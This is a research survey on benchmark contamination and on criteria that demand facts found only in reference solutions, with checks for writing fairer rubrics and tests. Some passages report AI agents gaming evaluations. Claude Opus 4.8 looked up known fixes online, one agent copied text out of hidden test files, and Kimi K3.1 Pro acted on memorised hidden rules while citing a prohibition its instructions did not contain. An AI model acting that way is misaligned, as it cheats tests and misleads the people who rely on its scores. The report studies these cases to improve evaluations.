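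Models A and B would also score 73.4% and 65.1% if neither recalled anything, but A's habits matched the author's 64% of the time and B's did 19% of the time. Nobody can tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

The formula also assumes that recalling the detail is independent of getting the rest of the answer right, which is doubtful because a model that remembers the name *get_annotation* may well remember some of the accompanying code. If recalling the detail always came with a correct repair, A would pass 63.2% of the affected items and B 17.2%, and the gap in total scores would grow to 10.6 points. Memory would presumably also help A on the fair items, which the example leaves out.

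### How much recent models remember

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) found very large differences between four *base models*, which have been through the main stage of training on text but not the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Qin and colleagues gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers. The study counted an item as leaked only if the complete question, any options or context, and the reference answer all matched.

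| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked items in HumanEval (short programming problems) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| Leaked items in GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| Leaked items in GPQA-Main (graduate-level science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score on 20 benchmarks | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

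On one HumanEval problem, ERNIE-5.5-Flash even reproduced the original's misspelling "examble", which a model would be unlikely to arrive at by reasoning.

ERNIE-5.5-Flash drops from first place to last when its leaked items are counted as wrong. This adjustment is harsh because the model could surely have solved some of them without help, so a fair score is probably somewhere between the original and adjusted averages. Most of these benchmarks also have definite answers, so they contain few solution-only facts. The study is good evidence that models differ in what they remember, but it doesn't show that they use memory to meet an unfair criterion.

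Models differ on larger programming tasks as well. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), agents build whole programs from a specification, and each task is based on a public project. To look for copying, the researchers measured what share of the 12-token sequences in an agent's code also appeared in the original. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 tasks, while eight other models never did. Two programmers with similar habits might share some sequences of that length, but probably not half of them.

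In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what models knew about each item in SWE-bench Verified before seeing any code. They gave each model the item's ID and a few fragments of the issue, then more fragments in later rounds, while experts checked its answers for correct information it had not been given. For every model tested, the experts found such information on more than 65% of the items. On more than 18%, the model recovered part of the actual repair or its tests.

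The 18% figure is more informative here, because the larger figure includes items where a model only named the right file. Anyone who knows a project can often guess where a bug is. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Liang and colleagues, in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53% for files outside it. The gap suggests extra exposure to SWE-bench, but the 53% shows that models can often name the right file from general knowledge.

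Chen and colleagues then disguised the projects by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, reordering definitions and rewriting code near the bug, without changing how the programs behaved. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models. Renaming caused most of the drop in the three models for which they tested each change separately.

A drop in score after renaming is weaker evidence of memory than it seems. When Bisharat and colleagues regraded the TLA+ answers by what the specifications did, ignoring names, the drop shrank from 10.4 points to 3.1 for Opus 4.8 and from 2.4 to zero for GPT-5. Most of the apparent memory effect came from grading that required names the models could not have known. Renaming can also make tasks harder. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a small model, lost 4.9 points on renamed tasks whose solutions were not in the training data they gave it.

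Chen and colleagues partly answer this. They disguised 110 items newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model solved 17.27% with or without the disguise. That is only about 19 items, so a loss of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed. The number of actions the model took is more convincing evidence. The disguise increased it by 76% on the old items but only 8% on the new ones, as one would expect if the model had been relying on familiarity with the old projects.

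### GPT-5.2 and the *edit_only* parameter

A model can remember a project without remembering the one detail that a hidden test requires. The best-known evidence that a model has remembered such a detail comes from OpenAI, whose GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible.

One of the tasks in which OpenAI found signs of contamination was django-14725, whose tests require a new parameter called *edit_only*. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that such a parameter existed, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and that the code it was working on might predate it. It then went ahead with the implementation. OpenAI says the model correctly identified Django 4.1 as the version that introduced *edit_only*. The model's reasoning was less certain about the version, but the tests required only the parameter's name.

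OpenAI thinks the model knew about the parameter from Django's release notes. If so, GPT-5.2 didn't need to have seen SWE-bench, and removing every copy of the benchmark from its training data wouldn't have helped. The item rewards knowledge of what Django's maintainers later decided, so a programmer who learned Django from its current documentation would have the same advantage over one who had only used older versions.

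This is one example out of 31, and OpenAI doesn't report how many of the others contained similar reasoning. Some of the passes could be lucky guesses or shared habits, and OpenAI may have misjudged some of the tasks as nearly impossible.

OpenAI also tested directly whether models remembered the benchmark. It had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every item in SWE-bench Verified, adapting its approach over up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the original repair and the tests, so in the cases that looked most serious, a second model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced parts of some original repairs or problem statements.

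The published examples vary in strength:

| Model | What it reproduced | Does it show memory of an open detail? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | The condition that the repair added to Django's login code | Partly. The condition matches, but the model put it earlier in the function than the original |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | A comment and several lines of code from the Astropy astronomy library | No. The repair deleted these lines, so they were in the old code that any solver can read |
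| Gemini 3 Flash | A new text pattern for checking usernames, with the line numbers | No. The issue, as the model recited it, already proposes that pattern |

GPT-5.2 puts the condition in a different place from the original. In the original, Django first looks for the username under another name and stops only if it is still missing. In the model's version, Django stops before looking, which could shut out people who log in with an email address. OpenAI describes this output as the exact gold patch, but submitting it could break logins that used to work.

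So the examples are good evidence that all three models had seen material from the benchmark, but only django-14725 suggests that a model could use it to pass an overspecified test. Public exposure also didn't help on some items. None of the 15 systems whose repairs Gerek and colleagues studied passed the test that requires "0-0-0", although the repair for that item is public like the rest.

### Looking the answer up

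A model with internet access can look up the original fix instead of remembering it. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined this for Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix. In 57% of all attempts, the model found the accepted change or the fixed file on the public web. In 9%, it found the later fix in the project history that came with the code.

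Jain then removed the history and blocked nearly all internet access. The table shows the results on SWE-Bench Pro.

| Model | Open access | History and web blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, lost less than a point. On another benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, blocking access reversed a ranking. Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by 79.2% to 76.3% with access, but trailed it by 71.6% to 76.1% when neither could look anything up.

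Opus 4.8's score fell by 14 points when access to the fixes was blocked. It would have fallen by about 55 if the model had needed every fix it retrieved, so the model could evidently pass in most cases without looking up the fix, though perhaps it sometimes remembered the fix instead. Blocking access therefore prevents lookup, but recall can still raise the score. OpenAI found less recall on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete repair.

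An agent can look up a solution-only fact directly. Jain describes an agent that obtained the hidden test files and copied the exact error text they required into its code. This would be cheating even on a fair item, but an overspecified item gives cheating a greater advantage because honest work has little chance of passing.

The ranking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026 after finding that some models copied fixes from project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. After the company replaced it with a different benchmark, GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Opus 4.8, which scored 73. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, so copying may explain only part of the change.

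Finding an answer doesn't always change the score. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) call a score misleading only if the evaluation made a shortcut available, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. An agent that opens the gold patch and then writes something unrelated hasn't gained anything from it.

That standard is useful for memory too. A model that recites a repair when questioned has probably seen it, but it may still solve the item by ordinary reasoning. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that had to design a sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. It submitted a published 60-comparison design with no sign of having searched for one, and got full marks. The criterion was fair because the design is optimal, but the score was weak evidence that the agent could find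 it on its own.

### Recall and inference

Researchers often check whether a model is recalling a solution by comparing its code with the original. *SWE Atlas* (2026) did this for tasks in which agents reorganise existing code or write tests, and found that most passing solutions looked different from the originals. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but much weaker evidence against the recall that matters for an overspecified criterion, because a model could remember the name *edit_only* and write an otherwise original repair for django-14725.

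Another method, from *Cross-Context Verification*, runs a model on the same problem in several separate sessions. A model that has memorised the solution should keep giving the same answer, while one that is reasoning should vary. But a model with a strong habit will also repeat itself. If it always returns an empty list when there is nothing to report, and the reference solution does too, this method could misclassify the habit as memory.

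Changing the hidden rule is more promising. Qin and colleagues describe a study by Schaeffer and Räuker of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work. In 23.3% of attempts, the model presented rules that appeared only in the hidden tests as part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of these rules, Kimi K3.1 Pro kept applying the old rule. A model inferring the rule from the task should have stopped applying it after the edit.

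Qin and colleagues repeated part of this work on a newer version of the benchmark. When Kimi K3.1 Pro solved the tasks normally, its output included apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. These rates are rough because each model had a single attempt at each task and a language model classified which statements were hidden rules.

Some cases are stronger evidence of memory than others. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and the hidden test checks that each voice stays within a certain range. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges, none of which the task mentions. A trained musician could give similar ranges, because they are largely conventional. In another task, about beta radiation in food, the model considered a correction to its calculation but left it out, citing a prohibition in its instructions.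 The task contains no such prohibition, and the resulting answer fell within the range that the hidden test accepts. Inference is a poor explanation for this choice, because the model's reasoning had raised a concern about the physics.

This is probably the best evidence so far that a model has recalled hidden requirements and acted on them, but it doesn't show how many points Kimi K3.1 Pro gained by doing so. No experiment has yet cleanly separated recall from inference for open details, and it is hard to see how one could with commercial models, because outsiders don't know what those models were trained on.

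Bisharat and colleagues avoided that problem by training models themselves. They split their TLA+ tasks in half and trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on each half, so that exactly one copy had seen the solution to each task. They did the same with a larger model, Gemma 4 31B. If memory helped mainly by supplying hidden names, seeing the solution should have helped much more when the grader required those names.

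| Gain in pass rate from training on the task | Grader requires exact names | Grader checks behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 5.6 points | 7.6 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.8 points | 8.0 points |

The gains were about the same size under either grader, so the models seem to have learned something about the whole solution, not only its names. In the formula, training raised *s* as well as *m*.

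The estimates are imprecise. Under either grader, Gemma's gain could plausibly be from about 4 to more than 12 points. Qwen's could be from about 2 to 10 points when the grader requires exact names, and from about 4 to 12 when it checks only behaviour. The training was also more direct than most contamination, because the models saw each solution three times next to the description used in the test. Models that trained only on the solution files showed no gain in correctness, but they passed so few tasks that a small gain would have been hard to detect.

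If the main result holds for larger models, grading by behaviour would stop correct answers from failing because of a name, but a model that had trained on the solutions would keep much of its advantage.

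## Checks made while an item is being written

The best time to remove a solution-only fact is before anyone has used the item, because changing a criterion later makes old and new scores hard to compare. Most of the checks below come from published work, but the papers have different aims and don't combine them. The order of the steps is original to this report, as are step 6 and the adaptations in steps 4 and 7.

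1. Find the words in the question, or the named convention, that support each criterion. This comes from the instructions Aggarwal and Hu give their judges.
2. Try to describe a correct answer that fails the criterion and a wrong answer that meets it. Both tests come from Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, which describes a system that writes rubrics automatically.
3. Reword the criterion so that it names a goal instead of a method, as Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaAnchor*, require for rubrics on research ideas.
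4. Remove anything that people could know only from how the original work turned out. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, screen rubrics for this.
5. Show failed attempts to a judge that had no part in writing the item. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SETA*, do this for command-line tasks.
6. Compare the attempts criterion by criterion.
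7. Tell new solvers the suspected fact and see whether only that criterion changes.
8. Compare models trained before and after the solution was published.

The first four steps need only careful reading. The others need answers from models, which cost more.

### Tracing each criterion to the question

Aggarwal and Hu require a judge that declares a requirement settled to quote the text that settles it or say which convention or existing code does. They also warn that mentioning a function doesn't settle every value, name or order that a test might check.

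One of their examples, django-13794, shows why a quotation helps. The issue says that Django's *add* filter, which joins two values on a web page, returns an empty string when one value is a "lazy" string, meaning text that Django produces only when it is needed. The hidden tests also require two lazy integers to work with the plus sign. The issue covers only the filter, so a developer could repair it correctly and still fail. Someone checking the tests might overlook this because the tests and the issue both involve adding, but would notice it when looking for a sentence to quote.

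Tkachenko and colleagues have a similar rule for rubrics. If a criterion requires a particular number, name, date or citation, that content must be in the question, follow from it by ordinary reasoning, or be common knowledge. Otherwise, a grader that checks only whether the content is present will give a higher score to an answer with invented content than to one acknowledging that the information is missing. For specialist items, "common knowledge" should mean what competent people in the field know, or the rule would exclude the formula in the bicarbonate question.

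Another step in *Rubricon* works in the opposite direction, to find missing criteria. A model lists everything the question explicitly demands, with a short quotation for each demand, and checks that the rubric covers each one. An item writer can do both checks with one two-column list that puts each criterion beside the quotation or convention that supports it. A criterion with no support may be overspecified, and a quotation with no criterion means the rubric is missing one.

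Tracing takes a person a few minutes per item, or one call to each model that acts as a judge. But a writer who wants to keep a criterion can read too much into a quotation. For example, "office workers" might seem to support randomising whole departments, since offices have departments.

### Testing a criterion with invented answers

Tkachenko and colleagues' *inverse test* checks whether an answer could get the central question right by another valid route and still fail a criterion. If so, their system must drop the criterion or give it less weight. When a question has several equally good methods, the system also may not use a criterion that only one of them can pass.

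Aggarwal and Hu use the same idea for code. In an example from their instructions, the fix requested in an issue is a clear error message when someone tries to export a file in an unknown format, but the test passes only with the exact words "Unsupported format: 'xls'". A fix that prints "Cannot export to xls" fails, even though that message is just as clear.

The *negative test* checks whether an answer could meet the criterion and still get the central question wrong. If so, the criterion may stay only at the lowest weight, 1 point, compared with 3 for a major criterion and 5 for a critical one. This works well for questions with one central answer, but it is too strict for a study design. Even a hopeless plan can have a control group, and no single feature makes a study sound, so nearly every criterion in the exercise rubric would fail.

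A better check for such items tests the whole rubric at once, and *Rubricon* includes one. A model writes the weakest plausible answer that still meets every criterion. A reviewer that can't see the rubric lists what is wrong with the answer, and another model turns the valid complaints into new criteria. With the original exercise rubric, a plan could get all ten points without explaining how anyone would measure blood pressure.

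Both tests depend on the imagination of whoever applies them. A chemist who knows only one explanation for a reaction will struggle to invent a correct answer that gives a different one. Writing down the invented answers helps because a colleague can then dispute them. Tkachenko and colleagues have their model leave its reasoning for the final self-check out of the output, so nobody can see which alternatives it considered.

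They also apply the two tests only to criteria that the system adds after its first draft. The model that writes the first draft gets a more general reminder that other good answers should pass. A later step flags criteria that an answer can meet by merely announcing a method, and suggests replacing them with ones of the form "Computes [specific result] using [specific method]". This makes evasive answers fail, but if the question left the choice of method open, it may also fail good answers that use a different one. Repeating the inverse test after the last edit is therefore safer.

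### Naming the goal instead of the method

*IdeaAnchor* describes a way to train models to propose research ideas. The model sees summaries of the earlier papers that influenced a published one and must suggest a new project. To grade the suggestions, Chen and colleagues had a language model write criteria for 14,183 published papers, usually six or seven for each. The model writing the criteria could see a proposal based on the published paper, but its instructions described that proposal as one valid example among others.

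The instructions allow criteria about a project's motivation to be fairly specific, because the earlier papers reveal the gap that needs filling. Criteria about the method must describe what the method should achieve. For example, a criterion may say that the proposal "addresses the encoding challenge" but not that it "uses Fourier features", which is one technique for doing so. The full set of criteria also must not point to a single method, because details that look harmless when checked one at a time can together describe the original paper.

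A model can be given these rules and still break them. Chen and colleagues print a sample rubric for a paper about training a model across many machines, some of which may send false updates. One criterion calls for the paper's own technique, "adaptive clipping", which limits the size of each update and adjusts the limit to the share of unreliable machines. A proposal that made the training equally robust in some other way wouldn't meet the criterion.

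Human review may not remove such criteria either. For the 924 papers in their test set, Chen and colleagues told expert reviewers to make sure that the criteria "faithfully reflect the paper's contribution", which could encourage reviewers to keep the paper's method in the criteria. The grading instructions partly compensate by requiring the judge to accept a different approach if it is valid and well explained in the proposal.

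Goals are also harder to grade than methods. Anyone can check whether a plan mentions 12 weeks, but deciding whether it allows enough time takes some knowledge of blood pressure. The item's writer can help the judge by listing a few acceptable methods in the criterion, as long as they note that others count too.

### Removing hindsight

Some solution-only facts are results that nobody could have known when the work began. Fan and colleagues address this in a system that learns which research proposals a scientist would prefer. During training, a "teacher" model receives information about what happened after each proposal, including the completed paper, its citations and other researchers' reactions. It uses this information to improve the rubric of a "student" model, which receives only the proposal and the literature available at the time.

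An auditor checks every change to the student's rubric. It rejects text that reveals later results, citation counts, reactions or the correct scores. It also rejects rules that depend on information unavailable at the proposal stage or are so specific that they effectively identify one proposal. For one part of the system, the auditor gives each change a risk score, which must be below 0.15. A change that passes must then improve the student's judgments on proposals that were not used to generate it.

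The teacher may still learn general lessons from hindsight, such as that testing a method on several versions of the same task doesn't show that it works broadly. An item writer can learn from hindsight in the same way. If the exercise trial lost many participants, the writer may reasonably conclude that plans should deal with dropout, but shouldn't require them to predict a dropout rate of 18%.

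Applying this audit to benchmark items is new, and Fan and colleagues don't report how often the auditor is right. The audit can also miss arbitrary design choices, because its screening relies at least partly on matching patterns in the text, which should find a citation count more easily. For example, the exercise trial's researchers chose the figure of 12 weeks before they began, so it isn't hindsight and should pass a check for later results.

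### Why the author is a poor checker

Shen and colleagues built more than 4,500 tasks to train AI agents that work through a computer's command line. An AI agent wrote the instructions, the reference solution and the tests for each task. Two automatic checks then confirmed that every test failed if the solver did nothing and passed with the reference solution.

One task that passed both checks asks for a script that compresses each project in a folder into its own archive and then writes a report. The instructions require the report to give the number of projects archived and skipped, and to list each archive's name, size and status, but they don't give the exact labels. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried the task five times and failed the same two tests every time, although it passed the others in most attempts. Those two tests required four pieces of text that weren't in the instructions.

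| Part of the report | Text the tests required | What the five attempts wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Label for the number archived | *archived_successfully* | *successfully_archived* |
| Label for the number skipped | *skipped_oversized* | *skipped* |
| Status of an archive | *ok* | *success* or *archived* |
| Name of an archive | *cli-tool.zip* | *cli-tool* |

Running the reference solution couldn't reveal the problem, because the same agent had written the solution and the tests and used the same labels in both. Shen and colleagues also told the agent to review the instructions it had written for ambiguity. They report that this consistently failed because the agent had just written the tests and solution and treated its own conventions as self-evident.

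Their remedy is a separate judge that has no memory of how the task was created. It receives the instructions, the test code, a record of how often each test failed and the logs of the failed attempts, and decides whether the task is merely hard or has a design flaw. The judge found flaws in 94 tasks, about 2%, and Shen and colleagues discarded them. For an evaluation, it may be better to repair flawed tasks than to discard them. Adding the four pieces of text to the instructions would have fixed the archive task, since it doesn't need to measure skill at inventing labels.

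The judge has two advantages over the author, a fresh start and evidence from real attempts, and Shen and colleagues don't separate the effects of the two. Judges may not always need attempts. Aggarwal and Hu's judges saw only the task and its tests, and in a held-out set they flagged 89% of the tasks that human audits had identified as overspecified. But a log showing five working scripts with the "wrong" labels is harder to dispute than a judge's opinion.

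### Comparing attempts criterion by criterion

Shen and colleagues' judge examines only tasks that every attempt fails, so it skips a task if even one attempt gets the right labels by guessing or from memory. It would find more problems by examining individual criteria that all or nearly all attempts fail even though the answers are otherwise good.

How the attempts fail also matters. If five good exercise plans measure blood pressure at 6, 8, 10, 16 and 24 weeks, the solvers evidently treated the length as a free choice. If all five choose 8 weeks, the required 12 may be arbitrary, or all five solvers may have made the same mistake, and someone who knows the subject has to decide. The archive task was closer to the second pattern, because on three of the four details the attempts agreed with one another but not with the tests. Five runs of one model share that model's tendencies, so models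 from several companies would provide better evidence.

A problem can also go unnoticed when a model habitually uses the labels that the tests require. The tests for the archive task check for other labels that the instructions only hint at, such as *size_bytes* for the "size in bytes" and *total_projects* for the count of "total projects", so a solver who wrote *size* instead would fail. Shen and colleagues don't list these as mismatches, presumably because GPT-5.4 chose the same labels.

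Pass rates can mislead anyone who uses them to choose criteria. For each criterion, *Rubricon* calculates a gap:

gap = pass rate of a stronger model − pass rate of a weaker model

The system gets five answers from the stronger model and three from the weaker one, and removes a criterion if the stronger model's pass rate minus the weaker model's is below −0.10. If no answer mentions a wristband, the gap is zero and the wristband criterion stays. If the stronger model has memorized the trial and mentions wristbands in four of its five answers, while the weaker model never does, the gap is 0.8, and the criterion appears to be excellent at separating good plans from bad ones.

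A low total score is no better as a guide. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build benchmarks and revise them to make them harder. They warn that a broken task, an impossible requirement or a faulty grader lowers scores just as real difficulty does, and that an agent rewarded only for difficulty could make its tasks impossible. They therefore had a language model review the quality of each version. Attempts can also take a long time. Li and colleagues allowed each solver up to 24 hours on a task, so a benchmark maker may want to run attempts only on items that already looked suspicious when read.

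### Telling solvers the suspected fact

If a criterion seems to require a fact found only in the reference solution, the item writers can add that fact to the question and collect new attempts. For the exercise item, they would add "Measure blood pressure at 12 weeks" and compare the new scores with those for the original question.

If only the suspected criterion improves, the solvers were missing only that fact. If other criteria improve too, the fact probably helped with the design, and finding it may be part of what the item should measure. If nothing improves, the solvers were failing for another reason. Each version needs a fair number of attempts, since a rise from two passes in ten to five in ten could easily be chance.

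With code, one fact can change many test results for a technical reason. In pylint-4551, the missing function *get_annotation* stops every test in its file from running. If solvers were told the name, all those tests could run, and many could pass at once even though the name didn't help with the repair. The makers would have to check the error messages as well as the scores.

Aggarwal and Hu propose adding missing requirements to questions and measuring how much solvers improve, but they haven't run this experiment. In similar experiments, He and colleagues tested repairs with and without a stated requirement, and Deng and colleagues removed whole sections of requirements from SWE-Bench Pro. Neither experiment isolated one suspected fact and checked whether everything else stayed the same.

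Adding material to a question can also give away the answer. In one of Li and colleagues' generated benchmarks, solvers had to decide whether a paper's authors had addressed a reviewer's complaint. A file that should have held only neutral evidence included a note that a table still lacked two comparisons the reviewer had requested. Solvers could answer from that note alone, and their scores were close to perfect until the quality judge detected it.

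### Comparing older and newer models

A model can't have memorized a solution written after its training ended. If newer models meet a suspected criterion much more often than older ones, they may have memorized the solution. Newer models are usually also more capable, so the makers should check whether they improved more on the suspected criterion than on criteria that nobody suspects.

Suppose an older model meets the suspected criterion in 10% of attempts and a newer one in 60%, while their results on comparable fair criteria are 50% and 70%. The unexplained improvement is (60 − 10) − (70 − 50) = 30 percentage points. Even a gap this large wouldn't prove that the newer model remembered the solution, because it might have learned a habit that happens to match.

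For coding tasks, Aggarwal and Hu suggest a version of this check that could help separate the explanations. They would ask models to supply the hidden detail from the issue alone, then again with access to the project's code, and compare the results across model release dates. The detail is probably discoverable if models can supply it only with the code, and more likely to come from memory if newer models can supply it from the issue alone but older models can't.

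This is also only a proposal. The closest completed experiment in the earlier sections is in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, which tested one model on items from before and after its training, rather than testing older and newer models on the same items.

Comparing models trained before and after a source appeared is of limited use while an item is being written. No model has trained on a new paper yet, and for an older source there may be no capable model from before it appeared, as with much of SWE-bench Verified. The comparison works best for solutions published in the last year or two, and for reviewing an evaluation some time after its release.

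### The exercise rubric, corrected

The first four steps are enough to correct the exercise rubric. The question asks for a study of at most 200 participants that tests whether an exercise programme lowers office workers' blood pressure.

| Original criterion | What the checks find | Corrected criterion | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a control group (2) | Some sound plans have no separate control group | Compares results with and without the programme, so that other changes can't explain the difference | 2 |
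| Enrols at most 200 people (1) | The question states the limit | No change | 1 |
| Randomises whole departments (2) | Mixes fair assignment with one way of preventing copying | Decides without bias who gets the programme and when, for example at random | 1 |
| | | Deals with the risk that colleagues copy each other | 1 |
| Measures at 12 weeks (2) | Other periods would do, and the method of measurement is missing | Allows enough time for exercise to affect blood pressure; accept 8 weeks or more | 1 |
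| | | Measures blood pressure in the same way with and without the programme | 1 |
| Uses a step-counting wristband (1) | An attendance register would do | Checks in some way whether people exercised | 1 |
| Plans for dropout (2) | A plan could earn this by saying that it will plan for dropout | Explains how the study will handle people who leave | 2 |
| Total (10) | | | 10 |

Surprisingly, the inverse test catches the control group requirement, which passed the earlier test as a convention. The convention is to have a fair comparison, and a control group is one of several ways to get one. Every worker could instead spend one period with the programme and another without it, in random order. The inverse test catches the requirement because it looks for a specific plan that would fail.

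The test also changes the criterion about time. An earlier version, "justifies the time allowed for blood pressure to change", is fairer than "12 weeks", but it would fail a plan that chooses a suitable period without explaining why. The corrected criterion is about the length of the period, with 8 weeks being sufficient but not necessary, so the judge should still accept a shorter period that the plan supports with evidence. An expert should confirm the 8-week figure from more than one study. Otherwise, the makers may only replace the period one trial happened to use with the period from another.

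The criterion about participation remains debatable, because a study could show whether offering a programme lowers blood pressure without recording who attended. Under Tkachenko and colleagues' rule, a criterion with this weakness can stay only if it has a low weight, and this one already has the lowest weight in the rubric, one point.

The check for hindsight finds nothing here because none of the original criteria mentions a result. Comparing attempts would probably expose the wristband, but it might miss the 12-week duration, which is common for exercise trials, so several models could choose it by default.

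Under the corrected rubric, the sound 8-week plan can score 10 instead of 7 if it includes a way to check participation. If it randomises individual workers, it can score 10 instead of 5, for example by recruiting from many offices. The correction removes the penalty for choosing differently from the original researchers, but a model can still get full marks by reproducing a plan from memory.

A judge applying the new criteria also needs some understanding of trials. The makers should either withhold the published trial from that judge or explain that it is one acceptable design among others.

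## How well the checks work and what repair does to scores

A check for solution-only facts can miss an unfair criterion or flag a fair one. To measure how often each error happens, researchers need items with known faults. Human audits have produced such items for coding benchmarks, and Aggarwal and Hu used them to test an automated check that scores each item's *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, which is how far the hidden tests go beyond what the question specifies.

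### The scale and the two judges

The scale runs from 1 to 4. The examples in the table are shortened from the instructions that Aggarwal and Hu give their judges.

| Score | What the tests check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The behaviour the question describes | Clearing a queue leaves items behind, and the test checks that the queue is empty |
| 2 | Also what a careful reader would infer | The number 2.5 rounds wrongly, and the test also tries −2.5 |
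| 3 | One visible result where several would do | The question asks for a clear error message, and the test requires exact words |
| 4 | How the programmer wrote the fix | Saving a name with an emoji crashes, and the test calls a private function and expects "?" |

An item gets the score of its worst requirement, since one bad requirement is enough to fail a correct patch (a proposed code change). Scores of 3 and 4 count as overspecified.

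Two language models from different companies, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, score each item separately. They read the question and the tests, but not the project's code or the original patch. The item's final score is the lower of the two, so the pair flags it only if both models give it at least 3.

Aggarwal and Hu withheld the original patch partly because it might lead the judges to treat it as the only valid solution. When they tried including it, the two judges' combined verdict changed on 5 of 138 items. Running the identical prompt twice changed the verdict on 6, so the patch made no measurable difference to the flags.

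### Accuracy on known cases

Some of the known-overspecified items came from SWE-bench. OpenAI had left them out of SWE-bench Verified because all three developers thought the tests might reject valid solutions, although they found no other major problem. The rest came from SWE-Bench Pro, and another team had later repaired them because the tests were too narrow. For known-fine items, Aggarwal and Hu chose SWE-bench Verified items where all three developers had approved the tests and at least 90% of the top 30 submissions had passed with noticeably different code.

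They developed the judges' instructions on 40% of these items, then froze them and scored the remaining 206 once.

| Judge | Flagged, of 112 known-overspecified items | Flagged, of 94 known-fine items |
|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | 89% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | 89% | 4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol alone | 94% | 18% |

Requiring both judges to agree removed most of GPT-6.1 Sol's false flags, but Claude Opus 5.5 did just as well on its own. A second judge is still useful when it isn't known in advance which model raises fewer false flags, and it adds little cost, since all the judging in the main study cost $94.

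The pair caught 97% of the faulty SWE-bench items but only 78% of those from SWE-Bench Pro. Questions in SWE-Bench Pro are longer and specify many of the details that the tests check, which probably makes the remaining gaps harder to spot.

The sample included only clear cases. Nobody has measured how the judges do on items on which experts disagree. Even the four false flags are debatable, because they are the items with arbitrary requirements that most solvers meet by habit.

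### How many items the judges flag

The pair flagged 117 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public items in SWE-Bench Pro (35%).

If the judges were as accurate on all of SWE-bench Verified as on the known cases, about 16 of their 117 flags would be false, but they would also have missed about 12 overspecified items. These errors nearly cancel, so the true share of overspecified items would be between 22% and 23%. The weakest part of this calculation is the 4% false-flag rate, which comes from only 94 items and could plausibly be as high as 10%. In that case the true share would be about 17%.

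Either figure is consistent with OpenAI's audit of the hardest items in SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers found narrow or wide tests in 75 items, which is 15% of the benchmark, and they didn't look at the 362 easier items.

The figure for SWE-Bench Pro is less certain. Aggarwal and Hu had no items from that benchmark that were known to be fine, so the check's false-flag rate there is unknown. Their figure of 35% is well above the roughly 24% of items in which OpenAI's reviewers found faults that make good answers fail. Some of the difference may be false flags, since the judges couldn't look in the code for a convention that settles an unstated detail. Aggarwal and Hu's stricter definition of an unfair requirement may also contribute.

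The top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified passed 31% of the flagged items on average, compared with 88% of the others. The judges flagged harder items more often, flagging 13% of those that developers expected to take under 15 minutes and 58% of those expected to take over an hour. But difficulty explains only part of the gap, because even among the quick items, the submissions passed only 41% of the flagged ones and 93% of the rest.

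### Loosening the tests

Low pass rates don't prove that the failing patches were correct. To find out, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 edit the tests of flagged items so that they would accept other reasonable patches. The model saw the question, the tests, the original patch and the judges' comments, but none of the submitted patches. It could decline if it thought the tests were fair. An edited set of tests had to pass three checks:

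1. At least one evaluation test still fails on the unrepaired code.
2. The original patch passes every test.
3. Submitted patches that passed the old tests still pass.

Aggarwal and Hu then regraded 2,186 patches from the top 30 submissions. Each patch had failed the evaluation tests for a flagged item without breaking any tests for existing behaviour.

Loosening a test lets more patches pass even if the original test was fair, so Aggarwal and Hu used items that neither judge had flagged as a comparison group. They told the model that reviewers had found the tests for these items fine but that it must loosen one requirement anyway.

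| | Flagged by both judges | Flagged by neither, loosening forced |
|---|---|---|
| Items with failed patches to regrade | 108 | 79 |
| Items with valid loosened tests | 93 | 76 |
| Failed patches | 2,186 | 417 |
| Share that pass the loosened tests | 61% | 29% |

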